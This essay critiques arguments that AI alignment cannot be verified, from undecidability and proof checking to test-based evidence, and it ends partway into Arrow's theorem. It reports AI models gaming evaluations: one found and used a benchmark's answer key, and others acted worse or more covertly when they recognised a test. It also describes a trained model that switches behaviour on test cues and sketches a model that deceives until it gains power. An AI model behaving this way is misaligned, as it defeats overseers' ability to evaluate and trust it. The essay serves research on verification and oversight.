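A language model writes text one piece at a time and stops when it produces a special end marker. Nothing in the model ensures that it will produce this marker, so developers impose a maximum length. An AI agent adds an outer loop, in which a program calls the model repeatedly and feeds it the results of its earlier actions. If the loop never ends, a judge that waits for the final output never receives one. Melo and colleagues conclude that putting a safe model inside a loop can produce a system whose alignment is undecidable.

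One remedy they offer is a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps. Another is to give the agent a reason to stop, by making its utility U depend on the time t as well as on the state s that it reaches:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R is the reward for reaching the state and C is a cost that keeps rising until it exceeds any possible reward. The paper states that this mathematically guarantees halting. It does so only if the agent maximises U and can always choose to stop. The first condition assumes that a trained system pursues the goal its designers gave it, which is the question the paper set out to answer. A counter outside the agent doesn't depend on the agent's goals.

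The agent may not need to halt. A judge, like the guard in the discussion of containment, could examine each action before the agent carries it out. Each step has to finish, but the loop can run forever without the agent taking an action the judge rejects. The judge does need to look ahead. A car heading for a wall can reach a speed at which neither braking nor steering will prevent a crash, leaving no acceptable action to substitute. So the judge should approve an action only if some safe continuation will still exist afterwards. Checking this requires a reliable model of the car and the road.

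### Does the guarantee have to cover every finite structure?

Gumbau Mezquita replies directly to Melo and colleagues by demanding a guarantee that holds across all the finite configurations a self-modifying AI might turn into. Gumbau Mezquita then uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 to argue that no algorithm can provide one.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a group of computers and a list of which ones are connected. Logicians describe structures with sentences like "every computer is connected to at least one other". Some sentences are true in every finite structure. The theorem is that no algorithm can list exactly these sentences, so no algorithm can decide whether a given sentence is one of them.

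The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine T, we can write a sentence that describes a complete run of T, from start to halt, using objects that stand for moments in time and cells on the tape. If T halts, its run is finite, so some finite structure fits the description. No finite structure fits if T runs forever, so the sentence's negation is then true in all of them. If an algorithm could list every sentence true in all finite structures, it would eventually list this negation for any machine that runs forever, and we could confirm that the machine never halts. Since we can confirm that a machine halts by running it, we could then solve the halting problem.

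But the theorem concerns an algorithm that must handle every sentence, while a developer has only one or a few safety requirements. People often prove a single requirement for infinitely many finite structures at once. For example, they can prove that a sorting program works on lists of every length by showing that it works on a list of one item, and that if it works on lists of n items, it also works on lists of n + 1. Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows that no mechanical method can find such a proof for every true requirement, but not that any particular true requirement lacks one.

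The guarantee also needs to cover only the finite structures that the system can turn into, and those depend on how it is allowed to change.

### Self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule that takes a program and returns its next version. The rule must be computable and must always return something, but it can otherwise change the program in any way. The undecidability theorem for self-modifying systems covers rules that meet some technical conditions and turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Its proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the next version is safe exactly when this one is".

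Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that no algorithm can take a system known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe too. That doesn't follow, and the paper's own example is a counterexample. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rule produces a new version that runs forever on every input except 0. None of the new versions is safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. No algorithm can decide whether the original program in this example was safe, but the conclusion is only about systems already known to be safe.

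Other rules do support the conclusion. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 when given the input 0, and each new version first runs the old version on the input 1 and then answers 0. The new version is safe exactly when the old one halts on the input 1, and knowing that the old version was safe doesn't settle whether it does. So whether safety survives is undecidable under some rules and trivial to decide under others.

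Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that a lasting certificate is available only for a system that eventually stops changing what it computes. But suppose a program gives the first n digits of π and answers "unknown" when asked for any later digit, and each new version gives one more digit. The program never stops changing, yet a short proof by induction shows that no version will ever give a wrong digit. This program is hardly intelligent, but it shows that a system can keep changing forever and still be provably safe.

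A more ambitious system could accept only those changes that come with a proof:

1. The current version proposes a new version, together with a proof that the new version meets a fixed safety requirement.
2. A checker goes through the proof line by line.
3. If the proof is valid, the new version takes over. If not, the old version carries on.

If the initial version is safe and the checker is sound, every later version is also safe, because the checker rejects any change without a valid proof. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because checking whether a given text is a valid proof is routine and doesn't require deciding whether an arbitrary program is safe.

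Gumbau Mezquita, who calls this method proof-carrying code, points out two drawbacks. The system has to pause while the checker works, and it must reject safe changes whose proofs are too long. Both drawbacks could be serious. Gumbau Mezquita also objects that certifying each version in turn never guarantees lasting safety, but here it does, because the rule for accepting changes stays the same and each version inherits its safety from the one before.

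The argument fails if the system can also rewrite the checker. The system would need a proof that the new checker is sound, and Gödel showed that a consistent formal system of the relevant kind can't prove even its own consistency. A checker therefore can't, in general, approve an equally powerful replacement on the grounds that the replacement never errs. The simplest solution is to keep the checker unchanged. This should limit the system only slightly, because it can get much better at finding proofs without changing the standard for what counts as one.

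Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the undecidability theorem no longer applies if the builder restricts which changes the AI can make to itself, as a fixed checker does, but counts this as a loss of generality. By that standard people are not generally intelligent either, since they can learn almost anything but can't redesign their own brains at will. Defenders of impossibility would do better to argue that a developer who accepts only changes proved safe may fall behind one who accepts any change that seems to work. That is a serious worry, but it is about incentives, and no theorem about computation establishes it.

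### Who checks the checker?

Another way to deal with a powerful AI is to have a second AI supervise it. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this only moves the problem to the supervisor. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss some violations, while one strong enough to catch them all must itself be a general, self-modifying AI that needs its own supervisor. The same is true of each supervisor added after it, so the last one in the chain is always uncertified.

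This is a good argument against relying on a tower of AIs that all keep rewriting themselves. But the claim that an adequate supervisor must be as powerful as the system it supervises assumes that the supervisor has to work out what the system will do, which a proof checker doesn't. The AI has to find the proof, and the checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones, just as a child can check a completed sudoku they couldn't have solved. The theorem about towers also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, which a proof checker doesn't need to do.

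Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that when AI writes software, it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people have also verified. So the regress ends at something people can read and test, although they still have to trust the hardware it runs on.

The regress argument has more force when there is no written requirement to prove. For example, no one can write down the requirement a checker would need to verify that medical or political advice serves the person who asked for it. A supervisor then has to use judgement, so it is fair to ask who will judge the supervisor.

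### True but unprovable

Gumbau Mezquita also appeals to Gödel's theorem, which shows that some safe systems can't be proved safe from a given set of axioms. For example, suppose someone alters the 748-state machine that looks for a contradiction in set theory, so that it does something harmful if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the altered machine is harmless, but this can't be proved from the axioms. Nobody has any reason to build this machine, though. Showing that a particular design is safe but can't be proved safe takes a separate argument about that design, and Gumbau Mezquita doesn't give one for any AI that somebody might want to build.

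A developer who can't prove that an AI design is safe can also change the design, just as an engineer who can't prove that a bridge will stand can draw a different one. Mathematicians don't have this option when they want to know whether a particular conjecture is true.

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) draw on Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour, and that powerful AI models will therefore be unpredictable. But an unpredictable system can still be predictable in some respects. Few people can foresee a strong chess program's next move, but it is easy to guarantee that the move will be legal. Similarly, a computer that can run any program can print only "yes" or "no" if its sole connection to a printer is a circuit that passes on just those two words. One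 undecidable question about a system doesn't make every question about it undecidable, and safety engineers can try to design systems so that the questions they care about can be answered.

None of this makes a proof likely for an AI already trained in the usual way. It might be safe for reasons that nobody can put into a proof of manageable length. But that would be a practical obstacle, and Gödel's theorem can't be used to estimate how often it will arise.

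### A safety policy that anyone can check

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims a limit that applies even to single outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because there is usually no shorter way to describe them than to list them.

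Hasan encodes an interaction with an AI as a string x that contains the input, the output and a safety policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Hasan also assumes that compliant strings are plentiful, meaning that for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the 2^m strings of length m comply. Some compliant strings must then be highly complex, because there are too few short programs to print them all.

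The theorem is that for any sound formal system T whose proofs an algorithm can list, and for every sufficiently large n, T can't prove any statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n.

The proof is a version of an argument by Gregory Chaitin. Suppose T could prove such statements for arbitrarily large n. A program could then search T's proofs for such a statement and print the x it is about. The program only needs to contain a description of T and the number n, so its length is a constant plus roughly log n, which is far less than n when n is large. But T has proved that no program that short can print x, which is a contradiction.

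So far this is correct. Hasan then draws the corollary that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant strings above any given complexity. But the theorem was about proving that a string is both compliant and complex, and the corollary drops the need to prove complexity, which is what causes the difficulty. The same proof shows that T can't establish "2 + 2 = 4 and K(x) > n" for large n, even though T can prove 2 + 2 = 4.

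The corollary is false for a simple policy under which a string complies exactly when its first bit is 0. Exactly half of the strings of each length comply, so Hasan's assumption holds with d = 1, and some compliant strings are within a few bits of the maximum complexity for their length. A verifier can certify any of them by checking only the first bit. Any formal system that can prove elementary facts about strings can prove P(x) for every compliant x, however complex x is.

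Nothing in the paper excludes this example. The definition of compliance allows any policy, and the formal system only has to be sound, have proofs that an algorithm can list, and be able to express the statements in question. Hasan remarks that the assumption doesn't require a complex policy. The example would still work if the policy had to concern the AI's output rather than the first bit of the whole encoding, because "the first bit of the output is 0" is just as easy to check. It would also work with any other policy that an algorithm can check on a single case, such as a minimum distance between two cars in a recorded manoeuvre, because a reasonably strong formal system can prove the result of any finished calculation.

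Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with the corollary, because if a proof of P(x) exists in T, then T could certify x after all, and if none exists, the system has no proof to attach.

### Proofs about real software

In November 2026, researchers at Google published one of the largest proofs yet about software in everyday use (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). They used a team of AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. Another is that a conversation can become secure again after a break-in. The proof applies to the machine code that a processor runs, so it doesn't depend on that code having been translated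 correctly from the programming language.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check. Nobody has to read those lines or trust the agents, because a small core program in Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. But people have to trust about 26,000 other lines, which state the security properties and describe how the processor carries out instructions. If that description is wrong, or if the stated properties leave out something that users need, the proof doesn't help. The proof also covers only a program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

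The effort needed for such proofs has fallen quickly. The best-known earlier example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of code required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

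When proofs are easy to produce, choosing what to prove matters more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. A theorem in a presentation by de Moura establishes that a version of the compression program zlib, rewritten in Lean, always recovers the original data, provided that the data take up less than one gibibyte. That size limit is an assumption that is easy to see. A proof that an AI "never helps anyone to do serious harm" would need many more assumptions, most of them about people.

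Several researchers want to extend this kind of proof from ordinary software to AI itself, an approach often called "guaranteed safe AI". They would combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a proof that the AI's actions will meet the specification if the model is accurate. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme of this kind with £59 million, according to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*.

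The programme has since shifted its ambitions from AI towards software. The 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals. Ammann (2026) writes in a programme thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA has moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for proof, cancelled a planned round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids, and chosen cybersecurity as its first application. It gives the speed of AI progress as the main reason.

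None of these changes came from a theorem. Ammann still wants to verify systems that contain neural networks. AI would search for a compact mathematical certificate, and a small checker would confirm it. The remaining trust would lie mostly in the specifications, which people would have to understand and audit. Ammann leaves open how much of this work poorly aligned AI could do, and whether it is safe to assume that the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

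## Does the finiteness of testing make alignment unverifiable?

Few AI systems in use today come with a proof of how they will behave, so developers mostly rely on tests. They give a model thousands of prompts, including some designed to provoke bad behavior, and look at what it does. Some prompts always remain untried, and several authors argue that this makes alignment impossible to verify. Their argument is about evidence rather than computation, so it would apply even if the halting problem were solvable.

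### Honest until New Year

A popular version comes from Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American. Arvan, a philosopher, calls alignment "a fool's errand", citing a proof in an earlier paper for the journal *AI & Society*. The article compares two rules that a language model might have learned:

- Tell humans the truth.
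- Tell humans the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lie.

Arvan's paper draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule "emeralds are green", but also the rule "emeralds are green if examined before a certain future date, and otherwise blue". Arvan similarly compares two rules that an AI model could have learned, one of which would make it lie from a set date if an AI had taken power by then. Before that date, both rules produced the same answers, so Arvan concludes that no research could have shown which one a model had learned. The date has now passed without an AI taking power, so that rule can no longer lead to lies, but anyone can write another with a later date.

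The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The evidence about a model covers only some of the situations it could face.
2. For every aligned rule that fits the evidence, some misaligned rule fits it equally well.
3. If two rules fit the evidence equally well, the evidence gives no reason to believe one rather than the other.
4. So evidence never gives us a reason to believe that a model is aligned.

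Premise 1 is true. Arvan supports it by saying users could enter uncountably many prompts. That is not quite right, because a prompt is a finite string of symbols, and a model with a maximum prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts. But Arvan only needs there to be more prompts than anyone can test, and with an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are more than 10^147 prompts of 100 characters.

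The article assumes premise 3 without stating it, and most of the argument depends on it. If it were true, we would have no reason to expect emeralds to be green tomorrow. People normally prefer the rule without the arbitrary date and are usually right, though philosophers disagree about what justifies the preference.

The *AI & Society* paper also concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because infinitely many misaligned rules fit any body of evidence. But infinitely many aligned rules fit it too, such as "tell the truth, and from 2030 also wish everyone a happy new year". Counting rules doesn't give a probability without a weight for each rule, and training doesn't pick rules at random. The same kind of counting would have made a fluent chatbot seem hopelessly improbable. A contributor to the forum debate *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* points out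 that the vast majority of possible programs don't produce fluent English, yet training produced GPT-4.

Arvan could answer that developers can see whether a chatbot is fluent, whereas a model that lies only once it has power looks just like an honest one until then. That is a good reply, but it replaces the counting argument with the assumption that training is reasonably likely to produce such a model.

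### When two systems pass the same tests

A more careful version is a theorem by Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*. A tester and an AI exchange messages, and the record of an exchange is called a history. An alignment hypothesis says how the AI behaves after every possible history, given any clues it has about whether it is in a test. The theorem has three premises:

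- **Finite testing:** the tester observes behaviour only on a finite part of the possible histories.
- **Conditional behaviour:** the AI's behaviour can depend on clues that it is in a test.
- **Hidden divergence:** two different hypotheses predict the same behaviour on every tested history, and different behaviour on some others.

Santos-Grueiro concludes that the tests can't distinguish these two hypotheses. In the proof, the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its messages. On tested histories, the messages have the same probabilities under both hypotheses, so each possible test result is as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

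The proof is correct, but its premise of hidden divergence comes close to assuming the conclusion, and the other two premises aren't necessary. Even infinitely many tests can leave behavior unknown, since someone who tries a program on every even number still doesn't know what it does with odd ones. A system can also fail on untested inputs without being able to detect tests, as a thermostat might below −40 degrees if nobody has tried it there.

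The theorem depends on hidden divergence. If we know that a quantity follows a straight line, we can work out its value everywhere from two measurements, because only one line passes through any two points. So finite testing can be enough when we know enough about what kinds of system are possible. Santos-Grueiro accepts this, and writes that the theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result", that behavioural tests remain indispensable, and that good behaviour in a test is not a sign of deception.

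A small simulation illustrates the theorem. An agent has to cross a grid without touching lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but are present only half the time in deployment. The simulation compares a robust agent, which always steers away from the lava, with one that takes a risky shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce. Over 100,000 simulated runs, the two agents failed about equally often in tests, at 0.009% and 0.008%. In deployment, the robust agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other failed 48.4% of the time. Testers could have discovered this difference by removing the guardrails from a few layouts, but they would have had to think of that test.

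Santos-Grueiro also trained a small Llama language model to behave this way. After about 1,500 training examples, the model gave the label "refuse" when an opening message announced an evaluation and "comply" when the message announced deployment. It made no errors on new prompts as long as the opening messages kept their exact wording. When Santos-Grueiro reworded those messages, the model gave the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and no valid label in about two thirds.

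This proves that such models can exist. Santos-Grueiro also takes it as evidence that a preference for simple rules during training won't reliably prevent them. That is less convincing, because the training examples explicitly rewarded the model for switching. The separate question of whether a model would learn to switch without such examples matters more for Arvan's argument.

### A verifier that can read the threshold

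Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, makes the stronger claim that no procedure for verifying alignment over an unlimited range of inputs can be sound, complete and tractable all at once. Tractable here means that the procedure's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the system. Agarwal calls this a trilemma because a procedure can have any two of the three properties.

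The paper presents two barriers, which Agarwal argues are independent. The "semantic barrier" comes from the known difficulty of computing what large networks do. The "statistical barrier" arises because a tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal argues that such a procedure must sometimes reject an aligned system if it never approves a misaligned one.

Agarwal illustrates both barriers with a system that has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. It receives a number x between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise:

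f_θ(x) = 1 if x > θ, and 0 if x ≤ θ.

The alignment score is the share of inputs for which the system outputs 1, which is 1 − θ. A system counts as aligned if its score is at least 0.95, meaning θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 scores 0.96 and is aligned, while one with θ = 0.06 scores 0.94 and is misaligned. Their outputs differ only on inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06. If no query falls in that range, the two systems give identical answers, and a verifier that uses only the answers has to approve both or reject both.

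But a verifier that can read θ only has to check whether θ is at most 0.05. The check takes one comparison and is always right, so the verifier is sound, complete and tractable.

Even without reading θ, a verifier can tell the two systems apart with one query at x = 0.05. The system with θ = 0.04 outputs 1, because 0.05 is greater than 0.04, and the system with θ = 0.06 outputs 0. If the verifier approves exactly the systems that output 1 on this query, it never approves a misaligned one, and the only aligned system it rejects is the one with θ exactly 0.05.

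Even that error disappears if the system outputs 1 when x is greater than *or equal to* θ. The scores stay the same, but the output at x = 0.05 is now 1 exactly when θ is at most 0.05, so one query gives the right verdict for every system in the family.

The example fails because the proof uses premises that the paper's definitions don't contain:

- **The verifier sees only outputs.** Agarwal defines a verification procedure as one that takes the system itself as input, and measures its running time against the size of the parameters. Nothing there prevents it from reading them. The proof correctly says that a tractable procedure makes only finitely many queries, but then treats the answers as everything it knows. Black-box access is therefore a tacit premise, and a necessary one in this example.
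- **The two matching systems lie on opposite sides of the cut-off.** The stated assumption is only that, for any finite set of inputs, two systems agree on those inputs and have *unequal* scores. Systems with θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.02 have unequal scores, but both are aligned, so confusing them does no harm.
- **The cut-off comes after the queries.** A further result in the paper says that any sound verifier with n queries wrongly rejects a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. Agarwal proves this by finding the widest gap between the queries and placing the cut-off in the middle of it. The result states this openly, but the proof of the statistical barrier also needs the cut-off to lie in a gap and doesn't say so.

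Agarwal's example of the further result puts nine queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the cut-off at 0.05. A verifier who knew the cut-off would not choose those queries. For every set of queries there is a cut-off that defeats it, but no single cut-off defeats every set. If nobody knows where the cut-off for real alignment lies, the difficulty is in saying what alignment requires, not in the number of tests.

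The trilemma may still hold for large networks. "Sound and complete procedures aren't tractable" and "sound and tractable procedures aren't complete" both mean that the three properties can't occur together, so the semantic barrier alone establishes the trilemma where it applies. But finite testing isn't an independent second barrier. Agarwal argues that it would remain even if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve. In that case, however, a fast verifier could read a network's parameters and decide the properties that otherwise make verification hard.

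An experiment in the same paper shows how reading the parameters helps. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. The verifier calculates the range of values that each unit can take. If a unit computes 2a − b, for example, and both a and b lie between 0.5 and 0.6, the result lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The verifier carried these ranges through the network and certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region, without having to try the infinitely many inputs in each box one by one.

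For boxes covering 64% or more, the ranges became too wide and the verifier gave no certificate. This happened because the calculation was loose, or possibly because the network didn't meet the requirement everywhere. Agarwal instead attributes it to the statistical barrier.

The statistical argument does work with stronger premises. Suppose a tester sees only outputs, must never approve a misaligned system, and knows that for every aligned system and every finite set of queries, some misaligned system would give the same answers. Then the tester can never approve anything. An outsider who tests a chatbot through a website and rules out no behaviour in advance is close to this position. Spelda and Stritecky make a premise of this kind explicit in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*. They prove that the number of mistakes a model will make on restricted requests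 can be impossible to approximate when access is limited to examples placed in its prompt. They add that this makes it harder for attackers to break a model's alignment predictably.

### Access to the parameters is not understanding

The company that trains a model has the model's parameters as well as its answers. The parameters determine how the model responds to every possible input, including inputs that mention the year 2030. Two copies with the same parameters can't follow different rules, although their answers may vary because the software chooses some words at random. So premise 2 of Arvan's argument is false for someone who has the parameters, at least if the model has stopped learning and its memory counts as part of the input.

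In practice, though, nobody can work out everything that follows from a trillion parameters. A single threshold is easy to compare with 0.05, but no known parameter of a language model corresponds to honesty. Arvan argues that research into the inner workings of models has the same weakness as behavioural testing, because it relies on observations from a tiny subset of situations. That is true of many current methods, which record a network's activity on sample prompts and look for patterns. But this research faces a different problem from behavioural testing, because the parameters settle which rule a model follows and no amount of past behaviour can. The obstacle is that we lack the skill to read the parameters.

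It is uncertain whether people can acquire enough of that skill. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes that fairly simple techniques have found rich, interpretable structure in large language models, but calls it quite plausible that we cannot reach the understanding needed for safety. In *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) distinguish methods that find correlations from those that change something inside the network and observe the effect. They favour the second kind because it can reveal the causes of a failure.

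Training records are another source of evidence. Anyone who read the training examples for Santos-Grueiro's model would have found the switch immediately, because every prompt appeared with both labels. Nobody can read all the text used to train a large commercial model, and a bad rule might emerge from examples that look harmless. But developers can save copies of a model during training and use them to find out when a trait appeared.

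### Models that recognise a test

Researchers have applied these methods to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This ability threatens the usual way of learning from samples, because a model that recognises tests could behave well only during them.

The evidence for it grew considerably in 2026. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from a web research benchmark. The model inferred from the questions' unusual form that they came from a benchmark, identified which one, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic has also looked for internal signs that its models recognise a test. It found them in about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in fewer than 1% of real conversations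 that users had agreed to share.

Models mention their suspicions less often than this. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7 contained such a remark. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the rate of such remarks as a lower bound on how often models recognise a test, since a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

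Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming* reports that when Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress signs of test awareness, the model in some cases took more misaligned actions in scenarios designed to tempt it. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, similarly found that covert behaviour increased when reasoning about being in a test was suppressed and decreased when such reasoning was added. Training against scheming had reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising tests.

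The effect may not always make models look safer than they are. The forum post *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda's "Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware". In either case, a test gives a poor estimate of how a model behaves outside the test.

Developers have sometimes discounted their own tests for this reason. In its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to give full results from a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model's outputs had often included statements that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in real situations of that kind.

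Internal evidence could help here, but so far it is imprecise. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with public parameters. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in internal activity to build a probe that scores how test-like a new prompt appears to the model.

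They then compared ordinary conversations with questions from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer of each network, the probe ranked a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random conversation over 70% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the probe is better than chance but well short of a reliable detector. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chat in style, subject and many other ways, and the probe may be partly responding to those differences.

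The probe's scores barely predicted which answers would mention a test. A separate model acting as judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the correlation between its scores and the probe's never exceeded 0.19. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's activity in the test-like direction, it mentioned tests more often, so the direction has some influence on what the models write. For two models with public training checkpoints, they also found that the signal was present before the developers trained the models to act as assistants, and that this training strengthened it.

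*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a special marker in response to signs of a test. Adding a sentence to its instructions saying that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Directly changing the model's internal activity had a weaker effect.

### Tests that look like real use

Another approach is to make tests harder to recognise. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how differently an AI can behave in tests and in real use:

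V ≤ √(2 · I)

Here V is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between the two settings, and I is how much information the AI's surroundings give it about which setting it is in. The formula assumes that tests and real use are equally common and that the AI has no other way of telling them apart. If the two settings look exactly alike, I is zero and the AI must behave the same way in both.

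Suppose an AI has a single clue about which setting it is in, and the clue is right 60% of the time in either one. Then I is about 0.02 nats, and V is at most 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If the clue is right only 51% of the time, the limit on V falls to two percentage points. That limit would be enough for many purposes, but not to rule out a catastrophic act that happens once in a million conversations.

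Santos-Grueiro's theorem doesn't need conditional behaviour, but such behaviour affects what test results can show. If an AI can't recognise tests, and testers draw them at random from real use, then good results are ordinary statistical evidence that it will rarely misbehave. If it can recognise them, running more tests of the same kind may not help, and the results could be very misleading. In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If recognising tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of real cases.

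Tests can still reveal danger, though they are worse at ruling it out. If a model does something dangerous in a test, it is capable of doing it, whatever it believed about its situation. After incidents in cybersecurity tests, for instance, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

Vishwarupe and colleagues also note that some tasks exist only as tests, so behavior on them can't be compared with behavior in real use. The same is true of the situation that worries Arvan most, in which an AI has power over humanity. Testers can simulate that situation, but they can't sample real cases of it.

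### Bridges and people

Arvan's argument applies to much more than AI. Fifty years of safely carrying traffic fits the rule that a bridge will keep standing, but it also fits the rule that the bridge will stand until next Tuesday. Similarly, a person who has always been honest might have been waiting for a big enough opportunity to lie. If evidence that fits two rules can never favour one of them, nobody can verify that a bridge is safe or have good reason to trust a friend.

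Arvan partly accepts the comparison with people, and suggests that AI can be adequately aligned only as humans are, through police, military and social practices that deter bad behaviour. But our confidence in deterrence also comes from past experience, which is equally consistent with punishment deterring crime only until next Tuesday. Arvan could reply that such practices limit the damage when someone misbehaves, so they don't depend on knowing who will. That is a reasonable case for containment, but containment works with people largely because few of them ever have enough power to defeat everyone else.

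Learning often succeeds in practice despite formal limits on it. *Three limits on understanding language*, a blog post by jacktlab, gives the example of Gold's theorem, which appears to show that nobody can learn a language just by observing it, although people do so all the time. The theorem covers learners who must be ready for a very wide range of possible languages. Children probably succeed because they aren't equally open to all of them. Similarly, engineers don't treat every rule about a bridge as equally likely. They know how steel behaves under load and that it has no way to track the date, so they consider it unlikely that a bridge will hold until Tuesday and then fail just because Tuesday has come.

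A computer can track the date, so an AI that is honest only until a certain day is a more realistic worry than a bridge that is safe only until then. There is a precedent in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which were sold with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. In that case people had written the software to cheat, and investigators could compare laboratory results with measurements on the road, which helped to expose it.

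People also behave better when someone is watching, but we have long experience of how they behave when nobody is. They share much of their biology and upbringing with those who judge them, and many people in history have gained power. A new AI model may have been in use for only a few months, and experience with earlier models may not carry over to it. The first failure could also be too serious to learn from, whereas engineers have studied many collapsed bridges.

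In other respects an AI is easier to examine than a person. Researchers can copy it and put each copy in a different situation, or restore it exactly to an earlier state and try again with one detail changed. They can also record everything that happens inside it, although they understand only part of what they record.

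## Which conditions does Arrow's theorem on voting need?

The arguments so far assumed that people agree on what an AI system should do. When they disagree, someone needs a rule for combining their preferences, and Arrow's theorem limits what any such rule can do. Mishra (2023) applied the theorem to AI systems trained on human feedback. The theorem also illustrates the method of dropping premises unusually clearly, because for every premise in its standard statement, mathematicians have found an example showing that the conclusion can fail without it.

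Suppose 100 voters rank three options:

- 30 voters rank them A, B, C.
- 45 voters rank them B, C, A.
- 25 voters rank them C, A, B.

Suppose voters compare three options two at a time, and A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 70 to 30. Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Arrow showed that the problem is not limited to majority voting.

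### Seven premises

A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's rankings of some options into one collective ranking. A profile is a list of rankings, one for each voter. The theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) presents it, is that no social welfare function satisfies all of these premises:

- **Three options:** there are at least three options.
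- **Finitely many voters:** the number of voters is finite.
- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible profile. Voters may rank options as equal, so there are 13 possible rankings of three options, and three voters can produce 2,197 profiles.
- **Social ordering:** the collective ranking is complete, meaning that it compares every pair of options, and transitive, meaning that whenever x ranks no lower than y and y ranks no lower than z, x also ranks no lower than z.
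- **Pareto:** if every voter prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
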